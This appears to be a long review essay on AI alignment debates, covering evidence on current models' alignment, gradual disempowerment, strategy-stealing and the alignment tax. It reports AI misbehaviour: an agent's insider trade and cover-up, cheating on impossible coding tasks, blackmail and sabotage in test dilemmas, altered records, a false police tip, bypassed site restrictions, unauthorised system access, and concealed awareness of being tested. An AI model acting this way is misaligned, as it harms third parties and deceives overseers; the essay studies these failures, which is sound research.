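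Garriga-Alonso reinterpreted a well-known experiment in which an AI trading agent made an illegal insider trade and covered it up. Its human colleagues had told the agent that they were counting on it and that a merger was coming. He thought it had reasonably concluded that they wanted the trade, and noted that clear instructions for or against such behaviour moved the rate to nearly 100 or nearly 0 per cent. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a model for honesty, using a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and the rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent. He thought existing tools would probably be enough, since each aligned model can help to supervise the next.

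He considered the objection that current models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answered that they are also too weak to keep a plot out of their written reasoning, and nobody has found one there. If models were going to become power-seeking, he argued, some sign of it should have appeared already.

Commenters disputed Garriga-Alonso's view that models are honest. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document. It invented some, and when asked for real ones, it invented more. Garriga-Alonso tried the same file and concluded that the model was unreliable rather than deceitful, though he said the result changed his view slightly. The commenter replied that the inventions weren't random and looked exactly like what a user would reward. Someone else pointed out that any invented quotation will resemble what the user asked for. Another commenter cited Anthropic's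 figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when told to report any task that was impossible.

A model that fills a gap with something pleasing isn't quite trying to do what the user wants, even though it isn't plotting against them. Whether this behavior goes away as models improve therefore matters more than whether to call it lying. If it persists in more capable models, it is a good example of partial alignment.

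To test how far Garriga-Alonso's confidence extended, one commenter imagined a laboratory that wanted an AI to stop every other attempt to build AGI until 2125, otherwise interfere with the world as little as possible, and then delete itself. Garriga-Alonso doubted that any system could gain that much power, but he thought the laboratory would have only about a 5 per cent chance of failing to align it. Another participant put the chance of success below one half, partly because the AI would have to behave correctly for a century in conditions unlike any that researchers had tested. The two were judging the same generation of models but disagreed about how far its good behaviour would extend.

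At least one person, Garriga-Alonso, took up slow failure because he thought the technical problem of alignment was nearly solved. His list of the most important remaining problems includes preventing anyone from becoming a permanent dictator and preventing economic incentives from destroying everything of value, for which he cited gradual disempowerment. In the discussion, he called oligarchy fairly likely. He also partly agreed that people would end up disempowered, but he expected the cause to be economic competition rather than misaligned AI, and said he had no idea what to do about it. His view leaves open whether people could lose control while their AI serves them.

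### Training that carried over, and training that didn't

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far good behaviour extends beyond the situations that developers train for. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had pretrained before it published the tests, so neither model could have learned about them from that publication.

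They began with the obvious remedy and trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI declined to misbehave. Then they tried versions in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In another set of examples, a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are short pieces of words:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
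|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI declines in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and explains why | about 30 million | 3% |
| AI declines and explains why, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was the most effective training data for its size and the least like the tests. The model trained on it also did best on misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas close to the tests barely improved the audit scores. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail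 rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements like these persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results count against the view that alignment training only teaches a model to pass particular tests. But Kutasov and colleagues used the same few dilemmas to test many versions of their training data, so the best scores may somewhat overstate how well the method works. They don't believe the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they have no systematic evidence of how well it works as models grow. They also say that aligning superintelligent AI is an unsolved problem.

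After models had largely stopped resorting to blackmail in the blackmail tests, other failures appeared. Anthropic's 2026 case studies describe agents that altered records, hid a code change, or mislabelled a transcript. Some acted to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

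Lindsey's judgement is compatible with the May results, because he was describing what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that carried over and found some. The May paper also describes training that carried over badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned from dilemmas similar to the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

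### Claude on real websites

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), one page described an unsolved killing and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

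Police software marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In other cases, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach paid data. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that some of the incidents happened during Anthropic's own use of Claude rather than in tests. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring caught such behaviour. It also published a separate assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

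The false tip is partly a failure of instructions, and a model trying to complete its odd task might have given it by mistake. That excuse is weaker for the models that worked around a restriction. Haiku 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained directly on dilemmas like those in its blackmail tests. The incident is what we would expect if that training had failed to carry over, though a single incident can't show that it did.

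The 2026 evidence fits partial alignment better than either extreme, at least for the models people now use. The strongest form of alignment by default is hard to reconcile with models that break into outside systems to finish a task. But the models in these incidents were using improper means to finish assigned work and showed no sign of a long-term plan to gain power, so the incidents aren't much evidence for the hard case. Soares expects models to behave well before the sharp left turn, so he could accept all these results without changing his mind.

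It is less clear whether partial alignment is stable. Developers have fixed some failures within a year or so and found others in more capable models, which is roughly what we would expect if partial alignment lasted. But steady progress could produce the same record if people were finding problems faster because they were looking harder. The incidents are reported without a count of the tasks that models completed properly, so they can't show whether misbehaviour is becoming rarer.

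### When the model knows it is a test

Some good scores may also be misleading. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said that Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have no misalignment at all in Anthropic's evaluations because it realised when it was being tested. Its near-zero rate of blackmail is therefore doubtful evidence of alignment, and its record in unfamiliar situations is more informative.

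Models don't always say when they suspect they're being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method uncovered cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it.

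Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings weaken Garriga-Alonso's best argument, which relied on being able to read a model's plans in its written reasoning. In 2025 the absence of any written plot was fairly good evidence that no plot existed, but that evidence gets weaker as models become able to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

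Even if no model could recognise a test, researchers couldn't safely test how a model behaves when it could go rogue and succeed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls such situations "dangerous inputs". Today's models have probably never been in one on the scale that matters for human extinction, since they couldn't defeat humanity if they tried. Researchers therefore have to infer how a much stronger model would behave when rebellion would succeed from how models behave when it would fail.

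Hubinger proposes building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study the problem and test their methods. He wants the next ones to imitate what long-term reinforcement learning might produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already tested their method on a model with a deliberate flaw, and AI agents with the method investigated the model more successfully than agents without it. Such a test has a known correct answer, which observing ordinary good behaviour doesn't provide. But researchers still have to assume that a flaw they created resembles one that a far more capable system would develop by itself.

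## Whether people would keep control if each AI served its user

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of the future even if developers solved these problems and every AI tried to do what its user wanted. Most of their critics think at least some people would keep control, and they often rely on an argument from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

### Copying a rival's strategy

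The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much. If buying land or lobbying governments works for the AI, people can ask their own AI to do the same for them. People who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources should then end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could steal it.

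Christiano was concerned with *flexible* influence, which people can use for whatever they later decide they want. They could start competing for this influence without first agreeing on what a good future looks like.

The assumption holds only if aligned AI is about as cheap and capable as unaligned AI. People also have to survive the competition physically, which is harder for them because they need things like clean air that machines don't. And they have to care about the long run nearly as much as their rivals do. Christiano imagined an unaligned AI that holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on future influence, while people hold the rest and spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then ends up with 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent, of the influence. He regarded this as a one-time gain rather than one that keeps growing.

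The contest also has to be close to zero-sum, so that whatever one side loses the other gains. A critic of the assumption used a small game to show what can happen when it isn't. Players A and B each value their own victory at 3. A values a victory for B at 2, but B gets nothing if A wins. If both lose, neither gets anything. A moves first and can surrender, wait, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both players. If A waits, B has the same choices, and if B waits too, each has an even chance of winning.

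Pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B would rather press. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from waiting and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, despite having the same button and the first turn. A could copy B's strategy but has more to lose from ruin. If every AI serves its user, there is no unaligned AI to play B, but a sufficiently ruthless company or government could.

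Wei Dai suggested in the comments that the "assumption" was really a goal, because researchers would have to work to make it true. Christiano agreed that the goal could use a better name. Intent alignment would meet only the first condition, and only if it took few extra resources.

### Wages, shares and taxes

Davidson's notes on *Gradual Disempowerment* take the economy, culture and the state in turn. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he doesn't think AI will end up with the money. Some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers and run more AI workers, so competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If AI systems still earned more than that, governments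 could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give it to people.

Davidson also doubts that competition would force anyone to let AI own property. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on capital or state benefits. They worry more about who would decide how to spend the money, and think some AI systems might "effectively own themselves". Davidson wants a stronger reason to expect this.

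One of the paper's authors objected that the argument about wages would also imply that no company could ever grow, because competition would make its costs equal to its revenue. But some companies earn more than their costs for a while and turn the surplus into a lasting advantage, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson agreed that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs. The author also expected taxes on AI to be as hard to collect as taxes on corporations, since an organisation made of machines could pass off its own consumption as a business expense. Davidson found this an interesting way for an economy to drift towards what AI systems want.

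Another difficulty, according to Kulveit, is that it is hard to own a representative share of an economy during a technological upheaval. Davidson replied that AI would pick investments for people, as venture capitalists do now. A co-author pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, with or without an AI adviser. Another reader objected that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and Davidson concluded that the rules would favour the humans with the best access. The example is better evidence of growing inequality between people than of wealth passing to machines.

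Kulveit's strongest economic point is that property is secure only as long as a state enforces it, though people in Britain and America tend to think of it as very stable. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. A co-author answered that wages limit how much damage a theft can do. Someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, but a pensioner who loses their pension might.

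Ngo (2026) gives a general reason to take this seriously in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when other people act against you. He argues that property rights depend on a legal system that will punish a thief even when the punishment costs far more than the theft. Economists tend to study small changes to current conditions, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant who executes only a few people for disloyalty can frighten everyone else into routinely denouncing dissidents.

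Ngo counts Christiano and Shulman among the influential people who often use economic abstractions to forecast the effects of AGI, and he gives the idea of people owning galaxies as an example. He concedes that economic thinkers correctly predicted the spread of AI and the enormous investment in it. One explanation he considers is that economic reasoning works well while institutions are fairly stable but less well over longer periods. By Ngo's definition, someone who lives on dividends and could do nothing if the payments stopped would be rich but not autonomous. Owning the money might therefore be worth very little, though it doesn't follow that AI would end up with it.

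### Buyers and what they want

Davidson's argument about culture depends on his argument about money. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but if people have most of the money, they will decide what sells. He accepts that AI will exploit psychological weaknesses, as TikTok already does. But he argues that the people it exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. He says this argument is not conclusive.

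Kulveit thought it treated culture too much like a market. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so whoever produces nearly all the culture also shapes what buyers want. His example was anonymous accounts that post about right-wing American politics but belong to people in India and Pakistan. Many of the owners have almost no money, yet Kulveit thought they influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

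Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, so they would still control what shaped their preferences. A co-author pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money, and that a clickbait machine may belong to a company with thousands of shareholders. This is a good answer because the shareholders could all dislike the company's effect on public life and still collect the profits.

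One reader was more hopeful, and suggested that the French court read Voltaire despite his politics because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make wit very cheap. Even if people who favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of all content, they might be able to make it as entertaining as the rest, and readers could choose whichever they found more appealing.

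Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder form of cultural disempowerment to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of these peoples make more elaborate art and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture could likewise flourish while losing its influence over everything else. Davidson's buyers might get exactly the films they wanted without much say in what AI systems communicated to one another.

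### Kings and presidents

Davidson finds it hardest to see how heads of government and the chief executives of AI companies could lose power if their AI was aligned. Like Shulman in the argument with Critch, he expects a few powers to dominate and their leaders to have truthful AI advisers. Perhaps dozens of people would be in charge, and they could sustain cooperation more easily because they would deal with one another repeatedly. If competition became too dangerous, they could wait in a bunker or have their brains scanned, let their AI compete for them, and later take control of whatever it had gained.

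Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control a state or a large company even now. He thinks the person at the top is often more a servant of the institution than its master. He gives the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for the king in about the 13th century, when he had a lot of say over the money. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to it.

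This leads to a dilemma about whom a government's AI should serve. If it serves the government as an institution, the state could keep running with nobody really in charge, while officials approve whatever the AI proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the rest of the state to fight that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the first problem and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

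The British monarchy shows that someone can keep an office after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that this happens without a fight. One reader pointed out that Charles I was executed and Parliament drove out James II, so later kings had good reason to give up the rest of their power peacefully. If AI followed that pattern, it would seize some countries by force and the others would surrender, which is closer to a sudden takeover. Another reader added that medieval kings never had as much power as they claimed, because they depended on rich landowners.

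A co-author suggested that leaders might also give up their power knowingly. A ruler might accept a bargain to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleases. If several rulers accepted such bargains to get ahead, more cautious ones would have to follow or fall behind. Davidson thought this required a misaligned AI, since an aligned one would go on representing the ruler's interests. The co-author disagreed, because the ruler had really chosen the bargain. Rulers might also fail to cooperate because they couldn't agree on how to divide the gains.

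### Ten times less likely

Davidson concluded that if alignment works, power concentration is much more likely than everyone losing power. He guessed that all humans losing power despite solved technical alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He had spent only a couple of days on the paper and gave no calculation, so the figure mostly reflects how unconvincing he found the last step, in which even a small elite loses power.

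He found the earlier steps much more convincing. Most people could lose their influence without anyone planning a coup, because the elite let markets and culture take their course. He considers this an important and distinct way for power to become concentrated, though a coup worries him more because it would concentrate power further.

Davidson also tried to construct a case in which even the elite loses. As in his story about partial alignment, customers prefer flattery, so companies stop offering truthful AI even though they know how to make it. To avoid admitting this, the companies deceive themselves, and soon even their own executives have no honest adviser. A minority who want the truth can still copy everyone else's investment strategies and keep their share of the world's wealth. But if they own less than 1 per cent, or if a majority vote decides how humanity uses the stars, keeping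 their share may not achieve much.

He still thought this danger was small. AI has to be truthful on subjects where people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to subjects where they can't. Employees would also have strong reasons to want an honest model for their own use.

Davidson suggested that governments could help people without capital by taxing AI and giving everyone a sum that they must invest and could spend only the income from. This partly addresses the risk raised in the paper that burdens would shift to the state, since politicians wouldn't have to vote each year to support people. Citizens would still need the state to protect their investments.

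### Paying the alignment tax once or for ever

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection to the paper in a discussion with several of its authors. He doubted that such a disaster was plausible if aligning each AI with its user took very few extra resources, and cited Kosoy's and Christiano's replies to Critch. In his view, people would ask AI what would happen under each proposed way of running an organisation. If it predicted that everyone would lose power, shareholders and officials would choose something else. They wouldn't need to cooperate with rivals, because each would be protecting their own power.

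Kulveit questioned who would be asking the AI. He imagined an AI telling someone that only a massive reform of government could prevent disempowerment, but that it can't help destabilise the government because AI systems loyal to the government are watching the AI. It offers the person some mental health advice instead.

Another author proposed a thought experiment in which two groups compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. People in group A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. People in group B ask for the same thing but add that they must remain in charge. The author predicted that group A would survive but its people would lose control.

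Greenblatt questioned the rule that only one group survives, but he was willing to work with a version in which B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete just as ruthlessly as A's. It only has to keep its people alive, which takes very few resources, and let them decide in the end how to use what it wins. B then wins almost half the time.

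If alignment is unsolved, B might stop for a month to work on it. B then wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a chance of 2/6. Greenblatt guessed that a month's work might have an even chance of success, so the chance that B wins with its people in charge is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a third of B's original chance, but B takes this loss only once. Greenblatt thought he and the author disagreed mainly because the author expected the alignment tax to last forever.

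Suppose a careful group and a careless one start with equal resources, and being careful leaves the first group with 10 per cent less than it would otherwise have had. If this happens once, the careful group ends up with 47 per cent of the combined total. If it happens with each generation of AI, the group's share falls to 11 per cent after twenty generations and about 0.5 per cent after fifty.

The author expected a lasting tax mainly because checking whether an AI is aligned takes so much work. Even if an AI is perfectly aligned, people take a risk by trusting it before they have strong evidence, and the author expected such evidence to remain very hard to get. Groups that skip the checks will get ahead. An honest AI that does what its user asks might also tell the user that it can build a more competitive successor with only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and the user might accept.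 If the risks are independent, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to 48 per cent after seven such offers are accepted.

Greenblatt's view is more plausible if aligned AI can take over the work of aligning and checking its successors. Automated researchers have already reduced several known alignment failures, but people could test for those. If the remaining ones are hard to recognise, the checks may have to start again with each new system. Nobody in this exchange had data on whether the effort required was falling.

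They also argued about what it would cost to keep people alive. Greenblatt put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 per cent of world output now, and less in a much richer world. A reader replied that letting everyone live as comfortably as they do today would take about 100 per cent of current output. The reader also argued that investors would choose a company that spends $10,000 a month on ten AI workers over one that spends the same amount on one person and five AI workers.

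Greenblatt agreed that everyone might soon be out of work, but said the owners of the second company could still be human and could cheaply support everyone else. He didn't think the typical person should find this reassuring. He also thought it pretty plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during the transition to very powerful AI. He objected only to the claim that *all* humans would lose control.

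### Advice for unwise users

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, didn't take a side. He could see why aligned AI should prevent slow disasters, since people don't want bad things to happen and can ask an AI what to do about them. But he also proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that only tries to satisfy people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack.

His example was covid testing in the United States, which official rules hindered early in the pandemic. Suppose half the officials ask their AI how to make testing legal, and the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment. Testing may still be illegal even though both halves get good help.

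Byrnes's argument also challenges Christiano's test of Critch's automated companies, which treats the owners' deaths as evidence that their AI wasn't serving them. Byrnes thinks this inference fails when people want incompatible things. A person may want a long life but also want to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief. An AI that respects the second wish is still following the person's preferences, even if the person dies as a result. The AI can also change what the person prefers by drawing attention to one side of a trade-off.

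Developers could build AI that gives more weight to wishes people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developers. Unwise people would still decide whether to build and use such a system. The system would also be designed to change its users' minds, so it is hard to say the users would be in control. Developers would also have to choose well the first time.

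Wei Dai had made a related objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that understands the user's real goals and pursues them expertly, especially if unaligned AI is there to take advantage of the mistakes. Christiano replied that he had in mind something more like making money for the user and ensuring that the user stays in control of it, rather than narrow instructions such as starting a car company. An AI with such a broad instruction could correct many mistakes about how to get rich, but it can't help someone who would never give that instruction. Christiano himself worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

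Another participant used strategy-stealing to answer Byrnes, arguing that if only one person in a hundred follows good advice, people's control over the future might fall by a factor of a hundred, but no further. Byrnes replied that some problems need nearly everyone to act wisely. A treaty to stop companies from abandoning oversight, for example, won't work if half of the decision-makers refuse to join.

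Byrnes shows that a slow failure could happen even with a perfectly obedient AI. How often it would happen depends on whether people take advice when the stakes are high. One of the paper's authors noted that political leaders already regularly appoint bad advisers. Davidson answered that AI advisers were less likely to give enough warning of a disappointing future than of one in which everybody dies.

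### People who fight back

Both sides of this argument mostly assume that the public will be passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that this assumption makes gradual scenarios less plausible. Jedlička says these scenarios assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while institutions decay, and that every social response makes the decline worse. They leave out people who organise to slow the process.

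Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the strike by Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, so they may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or independence.

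Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's welfare systems and labour protections might absorb a loss of jobs better than American ones, and China's Communist Party could restrict AI through its control of the economy. Several different outcomes would therefore be more likely than a single worldwide decline. The pattern could also break through what he calls a "social singularity", in which people expect transformative AI and respond strongly enough to change how it develops, possibly preventing the AI takeover that had been predicted.

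The criticism is partly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do consider corrective responses, such as a state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture, but they argue that this would give the state unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world. Jedlička's claim that they give little attention to organised conflict is more convincing. They mostly assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt, but whether they could depends on when people revolt. A programmers' strike would have seriously threatened a software company in 2020, but would threaten it much less once AI did most of the programming.

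The historical examples are also mixed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the Luddites did not stop the power loom. He gives no probabilities, and he allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. His paper is better evidence that a decline would not be smooth than that it would not happen. His argument also applies to Davidson's preferred outcome, since billions of people might not quietly accept rule by a few owners.

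### Disagreements about words and about facts

Kulveit thought the debate would benefit from a clearer definition of "aligned". If the word means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without being egregiously bad, he thinks his scenarios don't require misalignment. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, or that AI safety as a whole is solved, he agrees that they do. Davidson replied that even under the first definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so they still disagreed after clearing up the misunderstanding about the word.

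Some other disputes are about what to call an outcome. If a careless company wins a race and hands control to misaligned AI, Greenblatt sees a failure of alignment, while the author he was debating sees competition disempowering people. They could agree on every event and still use different names. Similarly, if a few hundred people own everything, Davidson calls it power concentration, but everyone else would also be disempowered. One participant put the chance of either something close to gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with a loss of democracy at about 40 per cent. Since that estimate covers both outcomes, it can't show whether Davidson or Kulveit is right.

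The choice of name can still affect which remedies people support. Someone who fears power concentration will want limits on what presidents and chief executives can order AI to do. Such limits would help much less if those offices lost their power, as Kulveit thinks they might.

The main disagreements about facts are ones that evidence could at least narrow:

| Question of fact | Evidence that would help |
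|---|---|
| Does the alignment tax recur? | The cost of aligning and checking each new generation of AI, compared with the one before |
| Would leaders get honest advice and act on it? | How often officials and executives follow AI advice that is accurate but unwelcome |
| Would property stay secure for people who no longer work? | How states treat owners who have wealth but no other means of pressure |
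| Does AI-made culture change what people want? | Long-running studies of people who see different amounts of it |
| Would people resist in time? | Whether strikes and protests still win concessions in heavily automated industries |

One disagreement is about values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy, even if living standards didn't fall. Davidson thinks people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand many decisions to truly aligned AI. People who agree about everything in the table could therefore still disagree about whether a future run by wise and loyal AI would be a failure.

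## Whether attention was added or taken from technical alignment

Slow-failure stories took attention from technical alignment only if work on slow failure grew and some of the people or money behind it would otherwise have gone to the technical problem.

Growth in technical alignment doesn't rule out that slow-failure stories drew people away from it, since the field might have grown faster without the competition. The stories may also have brought people into technical alignment. Christiano's 2019 essay describes what happens if intent alignment fails, so a reader who found it convincing had a good reason to become an alignment researcher. Suppose the stories led *S* people to work on slow failure, a fraction *d* of whom would otherwise have worked on technical alignment, and led *R* other people into technical alignment. The technical field's net gain was then *R* − *dS* people. There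 are some rough figures relevant to *S*, but nobody seems to have measured *d* or *R*.

### What researchers believed in 2020 and 2022

Clarke, apc and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which disasters they found most likely, and 75 of them (56 per cent) replied. This was in August 2020, after Christiano's 2019 essay but seven months before the production web. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then give a probability to each of these causes:

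- a single hostile AI that quickly takes over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*;
- many influence-seeking AI systems that fail together, as in Christiano's "bang";
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in his "whimper";
- a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI;
- deliberate misuse of AI;
- anything else.

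The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named causes and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". As a group, these researchers already thought each of Christiano's stories about as likely as the classic sudden takeover. The comparison slightly favours the "whimper", because that option only required people to lose *some* influence, which is much less extreme than world domination.

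Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, and 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. Answers for different scenarios were only weakly correlated, so the field doesn't seem to have split into a camp that feared takeover and a camp that feared drift. Respondents' median rating of their own certainty was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenarios also overlapped, and Clarke and colleagues asked readers to treat the results only as signposts.

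Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field. Some may simply have come to think that another disaster would happen first. Clarke and colleagues observed that this scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, most of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Respondents' views had apparently changed before much of the research did. But the published results don't show what the respondents were working on, or whether anyone who changed their mind also changed jobs.

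*Threat Model Literature Review* (zac_kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022), by DeepMind's safety team, covered ten of the main accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Eight end with misaligned AI seeking power. In the other two, the production web and Christiano's "whimper", the harm comes from many systems interacting. The reviewers traced both to "specification gaming", in which an AI satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. They therefore classified the slow-failure stories under a technical cause that alignment researchers already studied.

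*Threat Model Literature Review* found the production web plausible because society already has similar problems with, for example, fossil fuel companies. The only weakness it listed was the objection from Critch's commenters that solving alignment for one AI and one user would remove the existential risk. The reviewers analysed a version of Christiano's "whimper" without power-seeking because it differed most from the other accounts, although they thought he had probably imagined some. They then doubted that people would fail to keep correcting bad measures if no AI was working against them. The review judged each account by how well it helps researchers choose alignment projects, so a story whose remedies lie in politics or economics was likely to score badly.

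In a companion piece, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the DeepMind team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest, because many of the accounts make similar arguments. None of this suggests that slow-failure stories had distracted the team from technical alignment. But this is only one team, and a literature review is weak evidence of how people spend their time.

### How many people work on each

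By one estimate, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. The technical share had fallen from 75 to 55 per cent. Of the available figures, this decline looks the most like dilution.

If the technical share had stayed at 75 per cent of a field of 1,100, there would have been 825 technical researchers, 225 more than there were. But if the new non-technical staff were lawyers and campaigners who would never have trained a model, technical alignment lost nobody. The totals can't show which happened. The fall in the technical share may also be exaggerated. A researcher at one technical centre said it had about 18 staff, rather than the estimated 10, and someone at a policy centre listed as having 25 thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. In any case,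 most of the non-technical organisations on the list work on AI governance in general, only a small part of which concerns slow failure.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives estimates for particular kinds of research. Six of its research areas come under the heading "Multi-agent first", and one of the six lists *Gradual Disempowerment* among its recent work. Here they are beside some other areas:

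| Research area | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting models until their output improves | more than 500 |
| Tests of what models can do | 100 or more |
| All six multi-agent areas | 40–65 |
| Natural abstractions: concepts that different minds might share | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents: keeping goals intact when an AI modifies itself | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda: a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 3 |

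The multi-agent total is probably too high because it is a simple sum across areas, and some people, including Critch and Kulveit, appear in more than one. The total also includes work that has little to do with slow failure, such as research on how AI should reflect different cultures. But the review leaves out policy and strategy, so it would miss an economist who studies what happens to wages. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry.

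*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, puts the number of people working on alignment and control at around 1,000, compared with tens for many other risks from AI. Even if all 65 people in the multi-agent areas would otherwise have worked on alignment or control, they would have added only about 6.5 per cent to the 1,000.

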